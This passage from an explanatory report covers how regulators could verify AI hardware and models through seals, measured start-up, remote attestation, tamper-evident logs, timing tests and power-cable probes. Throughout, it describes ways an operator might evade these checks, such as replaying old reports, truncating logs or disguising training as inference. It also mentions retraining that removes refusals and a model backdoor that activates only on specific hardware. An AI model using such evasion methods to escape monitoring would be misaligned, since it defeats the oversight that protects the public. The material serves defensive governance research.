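Other alterations leave every safety module unchanged. Suppose the regulator wants to prevent very large training jobs, so it has approved 20 separate clusters of 500 accelerators each. The company then connects them into a single cluster of 10,000. All the seals are intact and all the firmware matches, so inspecting each of the 10,000 accelerators separately would find nothing wrong.

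In this case, the safety-relevant state lies in the connections between devices. Seals on the cables would help if the company had to move cables, but it may be able to join the clusters by reconfiguring network switches. Network taps, an option Baker and colleagues examine, would intercept the data passing between chips so that a verifier could compare it with the company's declared uses. A tap's records could reveal the large job even if the company restored the original network by Monday. Some taps could be added to existing hardware, but the strongest versions would require new designs for the equipment next to the chips, and analyzing their data is still an open research problem.

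Retraining can also remove a safeguard without any change to the hardware. Many chatbots have been trained to refuse certain requests, such as for help with building a weapon, and further training can weaken these refusals. The modules would probably record the retraining as an ordinary, permitted job, so a baseline for the hardware alone would not reveal the change. If the regulator also held a hash of the tested model's weights, a comparison would show that the company was now running a different model. Someone would still have to test the new model to find out whether it refused dangerous requests.

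Checking the main weights file is not enough, because operators also load adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that modify a model, and system prompts, which are standing instructions the model receives before a user's question. Either can change the model's answers while the main weights file still matches the baseline. Weights change constantly during research and development, so a rule against any change would be unreasonable there. It makes more sense to apply the rule at release, so that the public can use only the tested combination of weights, adapters and system prompts.

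### Flaws from the factory

A flaw present from manufacture is the hardest case because there is no earlier good state to compare with. If a module arrives with a hidden way to turn off its limit, the regulator's baseline photographs and hashes will include the flaw. The flaw will then pass every later inspection because it matches the baseline.

One remedy is to use the design as the baseline. If someone at the factory added a circuit, the finished chip will differ from the approved plans, and a microscope may reveal the difference. Baker and colleagues list automatically comparing a scanned chip with its design as an open research challenge, and they count untrusted suppliers among the severe security problems of relying on features built into chips. This comparison can't detect a flaw in the plans themselves, because the finished chip would still match them.

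The same problem arises in models. The Hacker News' *New Weight2Shell Attack Hides AI Backdoors That Activate on Specific Hardware* (2026) reports that the security company CertiK demonstrated a backdoor in an AI model that activates only on particular hardware. If such a backdoor is present from the start, the weights never need to change, so comparing them with the original file would not reveal it. A safety test on other hardware might also miss it. An operator who switched to a different type of accelerator could activate the backdoor by accident, even if every seal and signature were still valid.

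These cases involve both integrity, which means that nothing has changed except as the rule permits, and adequacy, which means that the approved design was safe enough to begin with. Tamper-evidence is about integrity, and it can support a claim of adequacy only by showing that the system in use is still the one that somebody tested. Baker and colleagues make a similar point about treaties. Even if a verifier can prove that a training run stayed below a computation limit, it takes a separate analysis to show that the limit addresses the danger.

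Integrity and adequacy can each be present without the other. A module that reliably enforces a limit set far too high has integrity but is inadequate. If an engineer repaired a serious flaw without permission, the module would be safer but would lose its integrity. The regulator would be right to investigate, because it could not know in advance that the change was an improvement. A module can also become inadequate without any change to its hardware, for instance when a researcher discovers a weakness in version 7. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for digital products, accounts for this by requiring an independent body that has certified a product's type to keep up with technical developments and decide whether they call for further investigation.

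### Where European law draws the line

The European Union's machinery regulation also separates recording a change from judging it. A machine must collect evidence of any "legitimate or illegitimate intervention" in its software, and of any modification of the software or its configuration. A similar duty applies to hardware components that transmit signals or data for access to safety-critical software. The machine does not have to determine whether a technician had permission, because people can judge that later from the record.

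The regulation also requires a machine to identify the software it needs for safe operation. A log of interventions and new versions of safety software must remain available to national authorities on request for five years after each upload. These rules become mandatory on 20 January 2027, according to Pilz's *Guide to the Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2023). EN 50742, a technical standard meant to support them, had reached its final vote by March 2026, according to the consultancy IBF Solutions.

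The regulation defines "substantial modification" much more narrowly. The term covers only changes that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan, that create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and that make further protection necessary, such as new guards that involve modifying the safety control system. A small software change could therefore appear in the log without counting as a substantial modification.

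These rules would probably do little for the safety modules directly, because the regulation covers equipment with moving parts, such as factory robots, and excludes information technology equipment that falls under certain other EU laws. But its approach would suit the modules well, because a complete log of interventions would let the regulator apply its own rule afterwards.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after an AI system has gone on sale or into use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the system's intended purpose. If a high-risk system continues to learn in use, changes that the provider specified in advance and documented do not count. The baseline is thus the original assessment plus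 a list of planned changes. Retraining that removed a safeguard could count as a substantial modification even with no change to the hardware, if the system was high-risk and the loss of the safeguard affected its compliance.

The Cyber Resilience Act, which applies in full from 11 December 2027, comes closest to a general duty of tamper-evidence. Its Annex I, reproduced in cyberresilienceact.eu's *Independent guide to Regulation (EU) 2024/2847*, requires products to protect programs and configuration against changes "not authorised by the user, and report on corruptions". Like most computer security, the clause protects the user, who in the example is the company. If the company switched off a limit on its own equipment, it would have authorised the change, and the regulator would have no grounds to object under this clause.

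Where an independent body has certified a product's type, the European Union also requires the manufacturer, under the Act, to report any modification that may affect compliance with the essential security requirements and to obtain additional approval for it. This would cover a manufacturer that weakened the certified design, but not an owner who altered a module after buying it. A regulator that wanted evidence against owners would need a licence or contract stating that the regulator, not the user, decides which changes are legitimate.

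## How measurements and records show that a digital state has changed

After choosing a baseline and a rule on changes, a regulator still has to compare 10,000 modules with that baseline, and it cannot send someone to read each module's firmware. Two techniques can do most of this comparison remotely. Measurement condenses a device's starting state into one short number. A tamper-evident record preserves what the device did after that and cannot be rewritten without detection.

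### Measured start-up

A computer starts in stages. A small program in permanent memory loads a larger one, which loads a third, and so on until the machine is ready. In measured start-up, each stage computes a hash of the next stage, called a measurement, before that stage runs. The timing matters because a program that was already running could substitute a false hash of itself.

The measurements go to a protected component that the later stages cannot rewrite. In most PCs and servers, this is a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), which is either a separate security chip or a protected part of the processor. The TPM does not store the measurements one by one. It folds each of them into a running value:

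r(i+1) = H(r(i), m(i))

Here r(i) is the current value, m(i) is the next measurement and H is a cryptographic hash. Software has no other way to modify the value, according to TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, a guide to an open-source firmware project. Arthur and Challener explain in *Platform Configuration Registers* that software can't remove a measurement once it has been added, because the hash is one-way.

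A toy example with four-digit numbers shows the effect. Suppose a safety module starts in three stages and keeps a running value, which begins at 0. At each stage, its "hash" multiplies the running value by 73, adds the new measurement and keeps the last four digits. Someone then turns off the usage limit, which changes the measurement of the settings from 8350 to 2961.

| Stage | Measurement, limit on | Running value | Measurement, limit off | Running value |
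|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Firmware | 4127 | 4127 | 4127 | 4127 |
| 2. Settings | 8350 | 9621 | 2961 | 4232 |
| 3. Monitoring program | 6604 | 8937 | 6604 | 5540 |

With the limit on, the second step is 4127 × 73 + 8350 = 309,621, which leaves 9621. The monitoring program is the same in both cases, but the third step starts from different numbers, so the final values differ. The regulator only has to compare 5540 with the approved 8937.

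The toy rule would be useless in practice because adding a fourth stage with the measurement 4517 would turn 5540 back into 8937. With a real hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find such a measurement.

A typical TPM has 24 registers, each holding a running value. TianoCore's scheme uses separate registers for code, settings and the security policy. The firmware must also record when someone turns on a debugging mode or turns off the protection of memory against other devices. Disabling an optional protection therefore changes a value even if the firmware is still the approved version.

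The scheme leaves out anything that varies between starts, such as the system clock and fan speed, or between machines, such as serial numbers. All 10,000 modules can therefore share one approved value, but that value would not reveal a stopped clock.

Each restart resets the running values, so the approved value returns if the company restores the approved firmware before an inspection. Only a report sent while the unapproved firmware was running, or a record that survives the restart, could expose the change.

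### What a match or a mismatch proves

A match shows that the module measured the approved code and settings in the approved order, provided the first stage worked correctly. That assumption needs its own justification. A mismatch shows only that something differed. The number 5540 cannot be used to determine which stage changed, who changed it or whether the change did harm, because an urgent repair would alter the final value just as sabotage would.

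Measurement records changes but doesn't prevent them. Secure boot blocks unapproved firmware, whereas a module that has only measured start-up will run it and record its hash. *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes the TPM as "an observer by design".

The verifier needs the event log, a list of the individual measurements, to find out which stage changed. The list can't be trusted by itself, according to the Linux kernel documentation's *TPM Event Log*, but the verifier can check it by repeating the folding with the listed measurements and comparing the result with the running value in the TPM. If the company edited the list to show 8350 for the settings, the calculation would give 8937, not the 5540 in the TPM.

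The log also makes approval more practical because a verifier can check each component separately. The server described earlier, with eight components and three approved versions of each, has 6,561 approved final values but only 24 approved measurements. Intel's documentation for its attestation service also shows how to test a single property, such as whether secure boot is on. However, a verifier who checks components one at a time may accept a combination that nobody has tested.

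Sometimes the log and the value disagree for no obvious reason. *Reconstructing an invalid TPM event log*, a blog post by mjg59, describes a machine whose log did not reproduce the value for the secure-boot policy, so its security state was unknown. The log contained an unexpected entry about an Intel feature that checks the firmware's signature. A regulator would need people who can investigate such cases.

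The measured value and the log do not show who made the change. To identify that person, an investigator needs other evidence, such as the signature on an update or the door records for the night it happened.

### Attestation and its roles

A distant regulator also has to know which module a value came from, so the module signs the value with its private key to produce an attestation. The usual vocabulary for this exchange comes from RFC 9334, a document from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards. RFC 9334 is informational, so it defines roles and terms but no binding protocol.

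*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, distinguishes an attester, which is the device that produces evidence about itself, a verifier, which appraises the evidence, and a relying party, which uses the verdict to make a decision. In the example, the company is still the prover, each module is an attester, and the regulator's server is the verifier. The relying party might be an office that renews the accelerators' licences, or a foreign government that wants to know whether the company is keeping to a treaty.

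Separating the last two roles lets the foreign government rely on a verdict without seeing the company's detailed configuration. Birkholz and colleagues point out why this is useful: a list of machines with weak firmware would help an attacker choose targets. By default, the relying party treats an attester as non-compliant until it receives a satisfactory verdict.

The verifier also needs two things that the module cannot supply. One is an endorsement, typically from the manufacturer, that the signing key belongs to a genuine module. The other is a set of reference values, the measurements that an approved module should produce. Without the reference values, the verifier could not tell whether 8937 or 5540 was correct.

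Reference values have been hard to obtain. In 2024, the NSA found that few vendors published them, which left customers to work out which measurements to trust. NVIDIA publishes them with each software and firmware release for its network devices, according to its *TPM Reference Measurements*. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* shows that a common format for lists of reference values was still a draft in early 2026. A regulator could also measure a module it had examined itself and use the result as its reference.

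For large machines with many devices to measure, RFC 9334 allows a lead attester to collect evidence from the others and add evidence about how they fit together. A rack controller could report on 72 accelerators, and its evidence about the layout could reveal rewiring that had left every accelerator unchanged. However, a fault in the controller would cut off all 72 reports.

### Old reports and old measurements

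A signature remains valid as it ages, so the company could keep a module's signed attestation report from January, change the firmware in February and present the old report in June. To prevent this, the regulator sends a nonce, a fresh random number that the module must include in the signed report. The January report would fail the check because it lacks the number sent in June.

With 10,000 modules, the regulator would have to track 10,000 nonces in every round. RFC 9334 describes an alternative in which a central service periodically sends everyone the same new identifier, and any report containing the latest one must be recent. Timestamps would be even simpler, but they require a clock that the owner cannot set back, and in many trusted execution environments the only available clock is outside the protected area.

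Birkholz and colleagues warn that a device may sign measurements it took long before, so a recent signature does not guarantee recent measurements. A module that started in January and has run ever since can answer a challenge in June with January's measurements. If someone altered the program in its memory in March, the June report would still match the reference values. Eclypsium's demonstration with the chatbot exploited a similar gap.

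The regulator could demand a restart before each report, which would interrupt the accelerators' work, or it could ask for measurements while the module is running. According to NSA's guide, such continuous monitoring still depended on future products. Someone could still alter the module just after it sent a report, so more frequent reports shorten the period of uncertainty but never eliminate it.

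### Hash chains and Merkle trees

Unlike start-up measurements, the module's signed record shows how long a training job ran, provided that nobody has changed the old entries. A hash chain protects those entries by folding hashes together, as measured start-up does. Each entry includes a hash of the entry before it, so the latest hash depends on the whole history.

Suppose entry 500 gives the length of a training job as 20 hours and the company changes it to 12. The hash of entry 500 changes, so it no longer matches the hash stored in entry 501. If the company recomputes entry 501 and all the later ones, the chain will be consistent again, but its latest hash will be different. A regulator that recorded the original latest hash beforehand can detect the change by comparing the two 64-character values. Without that record, the new chain will appear as valid as the old one.

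Checking one old entry against a hash chain is slow because the verifier may have to go through many others. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) reports that the proof for a random entry among 80 million might take 800 megabytes. Crosby and Wallach's own method needs 3 kilobytes and builds on the Merkle tree, an older way of combining hashes.

For a record of eight entries, the module hashes each entry. It then hashes the eight results in pairs, the four new hashes in pairs, and the last two together. This leaves one hash, the root. To prove that entry 3 belongs to the record, the company supplies three hashes: the hash of entry 4, the joint hash of entries 1 and 2, and the joint hash of entries 5 to 8. The regulator combines these with entry 3 and checks that the result matches the root.

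Doubling the number of entries in the record adds only one hash to the proof. For a record of 1,048,576 entries (2²⁰), the proof needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The regulator receives only hashes of the other entries, which helps a company protect any trade secrets in them.

A root hash identifies the contents of the record at one moment. Crosby and Wallach added an efficient way to prove that a later version of the record only adds entries to an earlier one. The company sends the regulator just enough hashes to recompute both roots, and the check fails if any entry under the earlier root has changed. Their method also lets a company delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. Their 2009 prototype handled 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, enough to accept an entry from each of 10,000 modules about every six seconds.

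### Protecting old entries after a break-in

An intruder who takes over a module obtains its current key. If the module has always used that key, the intruder can rewrite and re-sign last year's entries. Forward integrity means that a break-in does not allow anyone to alter earlier entries unnoticed. Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee introduced it in 1997 and developed the underlying theory in *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001). Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, credit them with first defining it for audit records.

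The module uses a new key for each entry. After authenticating an entry, it hashes the key to get the next one and permanently deletes the old one. An intruder who breaks in at entry 900,000 can compute all the later keys but none of the earlier ones, because that would require reversing the hash. The regulator keeps a copy of the first key, so it can compute the whole series and check every entry.

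*Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) combines changing keys with a hash chain. One of its examples is an electronic wallet that occasionally connects to a bank. Schneier and Kelsey wanted the wallet's record to survive even a successful break-in, so that the next inspection would reveal the tampering.

Forward integrity depends on the module deleting its old keys, so it suits a module that works properly until someone breaks into it. It would do little for a record on a computer that the company had controlled from the start, because the company could have kept the first key. Crosby and Wallach therefore assume that the party keeping the record is completely untrusted, and they rely on outsiders who obtain each new root promptly. A regulator would want the modules to change their keys and would also want to collect its own copies of the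 roots frequently.

### Missing entries and conflicting copies

Schneier and Kelsey observe that once an intruder controls a module, it will write whatever he wants. He can leave out a training job without breaking the chain, so detecting the omission requires a measurement from a separate source. For example, if the records show an idle weekend but the building drew as much electricity as on a weekday, the records are probably missing something.

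Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates power monitoring as ready for coarse detection. But electricity use alone is not enough to tell AI training from a workload such as climate simulation, and Ansari found no published study of how often power-based detection would raise false alarms.

A company could also cut a record short. If it deletes the last 50 of 1,000 entries, the remaining 950 still form a valid chain. The regulator will notice if it has a root computed after entry 950 was added, so only the entries since the last report are at risk. Schneier and Kelsey mark the proper end of a record with a closing entry, but Ma and Tsudik point out that this doesn't protect a record still in use. Their scheme merges the authentication codes of all entries into one code and deletes the separate codes, so an intruder who removes the last 50 entries cannot work out the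 code for the first 950.

All these methods reveal deletion but don't prevent it. To prevent it, Schneier and Kelsey suggest hardware that can only add data, such as a write-once disc or a printer. They mention that Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s, attached a printer to a network computer for this purpose.

Finally, the company could keep two well-formed records and show one to the regulator and the other to a foreign inspector. Each would pass every test described so far. The regulator and the inspector can detect the deception by comparing roots, because a single record has only one root at a given length. Crosby and Wallach suggest that readers share signed roots with one another, or that the record's keeper publish them where everyone sees the same ones. Two different signed roots for the same length would be evidence of cheating that anybody could check.

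Modules can also store one another's latest hashes in their own records, as Schneier and Kelsey propose, so that anyone who wanted to rewrite one record undetected would have to rewrite many. Someone still has to check the records, just as someone has to inspect seals. By Crosby and Wallach's definition, a record is not tamper-evident if its keeper knows that an entry will not be audited.

### A regular "all is well" signal

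If a safety module sends a message only when something goes wrong, its silence could mean either that all is well or that its cable has been cut. The module could instead send a signed "all is well" message every minute, so that a missing message would be evidence that something had gone wrong. Night watchmen used a similar system. They turned a key at each checkpoint on their rounds, and a gap on the clock's paper dial showed a missed round.

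Only a working module should be able to produce the message, and only at that moment. It could contain the latest measurement, the current root of the record, a serial number and a recent random number from the regulator. Without the random number, the company could collect a day's messages in advance and send them after switching the module off. Including the root also means that shortening the record would put at most a minute's entries at risk.

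Ma and Tsudik object that writing entries at a fixed rate uses computing and storage capacity. The burden would be light for the safety modules. If each of 10,000 modules sent one message a minute, the total would be 167 per second, about a tenth of what Crosby and Wallach's prototype could record.

It is harder to decide how long a module may go without sending a signal before the regulator investigates. At about five hardware interruptions a day, plus restarts for maintenance, unaltered modules will regularly miss signals. If the regulator investigates every missed minute, its staff will spend most of their time on harmless faults such as loose cables. If it waits an hour, someone could disable a module for 59 minutes without prompting an investigation. The permitted gap therefore affects the detection interval, the time between an alteration and its discovery.

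A reasonable rule might require the company to announce maintenance in advance, and require any module that stops reporting to supply new measurements and an unbroken record when it resumes. If all 10,000 modules stop reporting at once, the most likely cause is a network failure, but the regulator still won't know their state until they report again.

A machine can also respond automatically when it stops receiving confirmation of its health. RFC 9334, by Birkholz and colleagues, describes a watchdog timer in a protected part of a device that forces a restart unless it regularly receives fresh confirmation. The watchdog is meant to counter malicious software that holds a whole fleet of machines to ransom by blocking restarts and updates.

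### What AI accelerators offer in late 2026

Some of these techniques are already available on AI hardware. Aarne (2025) explains in *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* that platform attestation lets processors, GPUs and network chips prove that they are genuine and have the latest security updates. Confidential computing, which runs a program inside a trusted execution environment, can also prove which code is running there. Aarne proposes linking these proofs with tamper-evident cameras and access controls to make a whole data centre verifiable. In 2025, the technologies were still fragmented and lacked the precise standards that a law or treaty would need.

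NVIDIA has since extended confidential computing to whole racks. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in 2026, encrypts the connections among 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. According to VentureBeat, it is the first system to offer confidential computing across an entire rack.

VentureBeat also cites a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group. The survey found that 18% of organisations used confidential computing in production and 57% were piloting it, but that 84% of respondents had difficulty validating attestations. The consortium promotes the technology, so it had little reason to exaggerate the difficulty.

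These products let a customer check that a rented rack is genuine and correctly configured before sending it any data. The regulator in the example also needs to know how much computation the rack has done, which encryption does not record. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues reported in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (February 2026) that commercial GPUs have no tamper-evident way to monitor use. Even NVIDIA's H100, a high-end model that predates the Rubin generation, has no sealed log, and anyone with administrative control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress its counters.

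Ansari notes that engineers designed such counters for debugging, and judges that trustworthy on-chip metering still needs research and development. Ansari thinks the aim should be tamper-evidence comparable to what international nuclear inspectors rely on, rather than a chip that nobody can break into.

Attesting firmware does not establish which job ran on it. Even if a verifier can check the system software, confirming the workload's code and the location of the model and data is an open research problem, according to Baker and colleagues.

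Monfared and colleagues tested a way to estimate a GPU's use without trusting the chip or its host. A challenger sends the GPU timed puzzles, such as multiplying large matrices generated from fresh random numbers. A GPU that is secretly busy with another job should take longer to answer, and the challenger can check the answers with little computation. The researchers describe the results as indicators of use, not proof, and the puzzles consume power and computing time.

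As with most commercial security features, physical attacks lie largely outside these products' guarantees, and NVIDIA explicitly excludes advanced ones.

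## Whether a system can testify to its own alteration

Every attestation, signed record and "all is well" message in the data centre comes from a module in the company's own building. A sceptic could build a general argument on this:

1. Some part of a system produces every report that the system gives about itself.
2. Whoever alters that part controls the report.
3. A capable adversary can alter any part.
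4. Therefore, no system can certify its own integrity.

The conclusion depends on the claim that an adversary can alter any part, which is easy to leave out. Without that claim, the argument shows only that a report is worthless if the adversary has altered the part that produces it. Thomas, Schmalz and colleagues (2026) more or less accept the conclusion for machines protected by software alone. In *Designing Trustworthy Layered Attestations*, they write that reliable attestation without hardware support "seems hopeless", because a corrupted operating system could send a remote verifier the same report as a sound one.

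A module's report that its firmware has changed is much more credible than a report that it has not. The regulator has reason to believe a report of change, since an intruder who controlled the reporting would normally have suppressed it. A system can therefore reveal an alteration that missed the reporting part. A report of "no change", however, may come from an intact module or from a thoroughly altered one.

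### Thompson's compiler

The classic illustration comes from Ken Thompson's Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described an alteration to a compiler, the program that translates human-readable source code into the binary code that a machine runs. The compiler for the language C was itself written in C, so an older version had to compile each new one.

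Thompson began with a harmless consequence of this. Suppose programmers want the compiler to recognise a new symbol for a vertical tab, which the machine represents by the number 11. They write 11 into the compiler's source code once and compile it. They can then replace the number with the symbol in the source, because the new binary already translates the symbol into 11. From then on, every new compiler gets the number from the previous binary, although it no longer appears in the source.

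A malicious change can spread the same way. Thompson's altered compiler inserted a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program, and it inserted the whole alteration again whenever it compiled a clean copy of the compiler. He could then restore the original source code, leaving "no trace in source anywhere". An auditor could read every line of both programs, find nothing wrong, and still get the altered versions when rebuilding them from the clean source. A regulator who approved the source code of the modules' firmware and then let the company compile it would likewise be unable to tell from the source whether the compiled firmware had been altered.

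Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself, which is a stronger conclusion than his example requires. He added that such alterations become harder to detect at lower levels of a machine, and almost impossible to detect in microcode, the instructions inside a processor. In his example, the alteration was still present in the binary, so an auditor who hadn't written all the code could still use an unrelated compiler, one Thompson never touched, to help expose it. The auditor could build the C compiler from the clean source with that compiler, use the newly built compiler to compile the same source again, and compare the result with the suspect binary. If compilation always gives the same output for the same input, a difference would be a warning.

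### Moving the question to the root of trust

The usual reply to the sceptic is that the adversary cannot alter some parts. If nobody can alter the root of trust, its measurements of the next component are sound, and whether the whole server can be trusted depends on one small part. This helps because reviewers can study a short program in permanent memory far more thoroughly than all the software on a server.

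But attestation with keys shifts trust to the people who install the keys and those who distribute the matching certificates, as Gligor and Woo (2019) point out in *Establishing Software Root of Trust Unconditionally*. A supplier cannot guarantee that its keys are secret if its government can compel it to hand them over. Recovering from a leak is also difficult. Doku and Dinda (2025) observe in *TrustCheckpoints* that once an intruder has a device's secrets, no cryptographic test can show whether the device is still infected, because the intruder can answer the test as well as the device can.

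Rival states would have even less reason to trust the same root. In *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Cankaya cites researchers who sabotaged a chip design by changing only the distribution of dopants, the trace elements that give silicon its electrical properties. They did not add or move any circuits, so even an electron microscope would be unlikely to reveal the change. Cankaya also says arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

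A protected root therefore works well for a regulator that trusts the manufacturer and suspects only the company's programmers, but poorly for a state that suspects the manufacturer's government.

### Recent or deep

Checks made after start-up depend on programs that may have changed since the root of trust measured them. *Confining Adversary Actions via Measurement* (Rowe, 2016) works out what an adversary must do to evade a chain of such checks.

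In Rowe's example, a company lets a computer join its network only after a virus scan. The scanner depends on the kernel, the core of the operating system, for an accurate view of the files. One checking program examines the scanner and another examines the kernel. The root of trust measured both checking programs when the computer started.

Suppose an intruder has hidden malware in the files. If the scan comes before the check on the scanner, the intruder could have corrupted the scanner months ago so that it reports no malware, then repaired it between the scan and the check. This plan fails if the scanner and the kernel are both checked before the scan. The intruder must then corrupt either one in the short interval between its check and the scan, or must already have corrupted one of the checking programs.

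Rowe generalised this into a theorem. For any component *t*, let D₁(*t*) be the parts that measure *t*, together with the parts they need in order to run properly. Let D₂(*t*) be the parts on which D₁(*t*) depends in the same way. In the example, D₁ of the files consists of the scanner and the kernel, and D₂ consists of the two checking programs. Suppose the system measures the parts in D₁(*t*) before it measures *t*, and no measurement shows a problem even though *t* is corrupt. Then the adversary must have done at least one of two things:

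- corrupted a part in D₁(*t*) after that part's own measurement, which Rowe calls a recent corruption;
- corrupted a part in D₂(*t*), which Rowe calls a deep corruption.

The proof assumes that the root of trust is sound, that the verifier knows the order in which the measurements took place, and that no component depends on itself, even indirectly. It also assumes that a corrupted measurer can always make its target look healthy, and that a sound measurer in sound surroundings never makes a mistake. That last assumption is reasonable for a hash of firmware but optimistic for a virus scanner. Rowe acknowledges that circular dependencies are "surprisingly common in production systems", and that some ways of using a TPM let an adversary misrepresent the order of the measurements.

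A verifier can leave little time for a recent corruption by starting the process with a random number and rejecting late answers. This would seriously hinder an outside intruder, but it would hinder the company less, because the company can rehearse on spare modules and automate the change. A deep corruption may also have been made long before the process began, if the root has not measured the checking programs since start-up.

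A regulator can use the theorem to work out where an undetected adversary must have been, and therefore which components need the most protection. The theorem doesn't refute the sceptic, since an adversary can still escape detection.

Thomas and colleagues, including Rowe, have built a system like this. Their Linux computer filters email as it passes from a restricted network to a more open one. A TPM anchors the measurements, and one tool repeatedly examines the running kernel. Attestation slowed the system by only about 1.3%, so the slowdown is not a serious objection. But the researchers assumed an adversary who would not attack two weaknesses in the standard components. They also rely on hardware to anchor trust against adversaries with access only to software, while the company in the example has the hardware as well.

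### A task with no room for anything else

Gligor and Woo question whether an intruder who controls a device also controls everything about its report. The intruder can choose the device's answer but cannot make its processor run faster than its design allows. Gligor and Woo therefore propose a test that uses no secret keys or trusted hardware module in the device.

The verifier instructs the device to fill its memory with content the verifier has chosen. Because an infected device may not comply, the verifier then sends fresh random numbers, which the device must use to compute a result that depends on every word in its memory. The computation occupies the processor's registers (its fastest storage) and takes a known minimum time. If malware stays in part of the memory, it has to reconstruct the missing content during the test, which requires time or space that the device doesn't have. A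 correct answer on time therefore shows that the memory holds the chosen content and nothing else.

The computation is a polynomial whose coefficients come from the memory. As a toy example, suppose the memory contains the words 5, 3 and 8, and the verifier sends *x* = 10. The device computes 8*x*² + 3*x* + 5 and keeps the remainder after dividing by 97. The quickest method, Horner's rule, starts with 8, multiplies by 10 and adds 3 to get 83, then multiplies by 10 and adds 5 to get 835. The remainder is 59. If malware had changed the 3 to a 4, the remainder would be 69.

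In the real test, the device combines each word with random values, so it cannot take a shortcut through blank memory. Gligor and Woo prove that, except with a tiny probability, no program can use less time or memory than Horner's rule in their detailed model of a computer. On a 64-bit machine with up to 16 processors and controllers, malware has less than a 1 in 2⁵⁵ chance of surviving one run.

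The guarantee holds only if the verifier has exact specifications of the machine, a source of true random numbers and a direct connection that does not pass through any component under test. The verifier must challenge all the processors and controllers at the same time, or one could do another's work. Nothing may interrupt the task. The specifications must also match the real hardware, because a chip that was secretly faster would have time to spare.

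Doku and Dinda built the first working version on a small circuit board with an ARM processor. It checked 192 kilobytes of on-chip memory in about 10 seconds, scanning it 500 times so that the small delays caused by hidden malware added up. It could detect a single malicious instruction, with few false alarms. The processor's clock had to stay at a fixed speed, since a temperature change could shift the result by tens of milliseconds. Doku and Dinda mention hardware implants among the things timing can expose, but their threat model assumes nobody has altered the hardware.

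AI accelerators meet these conditions poorly. An accelerator has far more memory than the test board, thousands of processing units, and a clock speed that varies with load and temperature. Gligor and Woo exclude GPUs in a footnote because, they argue, malware in a GPU does not survive a restart. That argument offers little assurance about data-centre accelerators, because their components have their own firmware.

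*SAGE* (Ivanov, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2023) adapts the timed approach to an NVIDIA A100. A test program occupies all of the GPU's multiprocessors and computes a checksum over its own code, while a protected program on the same computer measures how long this takes. The paper assumes that the GPU's hardware and firmware can be trusted, that the attacker is remote, and that the verifier knows the exact configuration because the machine's owner or a trusted cloud provider manages it. A regulator that suspects the owner would have to reject most of these assumptions.

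The small safety module is a more promising candidate. Suppose it has a million bytes of memory and a fixed clock, and the time needed for the check grows in proportion to the memory. At the speed of Doku and Dinda's prototype, an inspector with a timer could check one module in under a minute, or all 10,000 in about six days. The check would still cover only the moment when it was run, and someone would have to confirm separately that the module contained the original chip.

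### A probe on the power cable

An outside instrument avoids the problem because its report does not come from the system. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (September 2026) tested whether an observer could tell from a GPU's power supply what the GPU was doing. Like Monfared and colleagues, they do not trust the GPU's own readings, because the operator could forge them or replay old ones from a permitted job.

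A probe clamped around the power cables of one NVIDIA H200 measured the current about ten million times a second, in five-second recordings. The main data set had 930 recordings, covering 17 freely downloadable language models with between 4 and 21 billion weights and 25 tasks unrelated to AI. A statistical classifier distinguished between training, inference (running an already trained model) and other computation, and was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen before. Training is recognisable because the GPU draws less power when it periodically updates the model's weights.

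Gargiulo and Kulp then acted as a dishonest operator would, making 680 further recordings with four methods of disguising training as inference. Each time, they trained the classifier on examples of three disguises and tested it on the fourth. It caught at least 99% of the training runs for three of the disguises, but only 48–88% for the hardest one. An extra rule that looks for the brief drop in power raised this to at least 98%. They added the rule to catch that particular disguise, so the higher figure is weak evidence of how well the detector would handle a new one.

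The disguises also slowed training by between 28% and 69% in the cases measured. This is perhaps the most encouraging result for a regulator, because a company can forge a reading with almost no effort but can hide from the probe only by changing the computation itself and losing much of its speed.

The study used a single GPU and fairly small models, so it doesn't establish how well the method would work in a cluster of 10,000 GPUs. The probe identifies only the type of work being done, so its reading is evidence of alteration only when it contradicts the module's record. If the signed record lists inference while the reading from the power cable indicates training, at least one of the two is wrong, and the regulator knows which accelerator to examine. The company could tamper with the probe too. Gargiulo and Kulp accept that the probe would need its own protection and that the regulator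 would probably have to monitor the site continuously.

### Cross-checks without a shared chip

Cankaya's draft extends the idea of outside witnesses to two states that refuse to trust each other's electronics, and proposes a system that requires no digital device trusted by both.

Optical splitters copy the data that enters and leaves each group of accelerators. Network taps with fixed circuits and no software compute hashes of the copy. The verifier receives only the hashes, which don't reveal the content, while the prover keeps the data. A second splitter gives the prover a copy of everything the taps send out. The prover can recompute the hashes and would notice if the verifier's equipment were leaking secrets.

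Later, the verifier chooses some of the hashes at random, and the prover must produce the matching data in a sealed computing environment inside the data centre. The environment contains at least three small clusters of computers from different supply chains, one trusted by the prover, one by the verifier and one by a third party. Each cluster checks the data against the hashes, repeats the computation the prover reported, and compares the results. A verdict leaves the environment only if the clusters agree.

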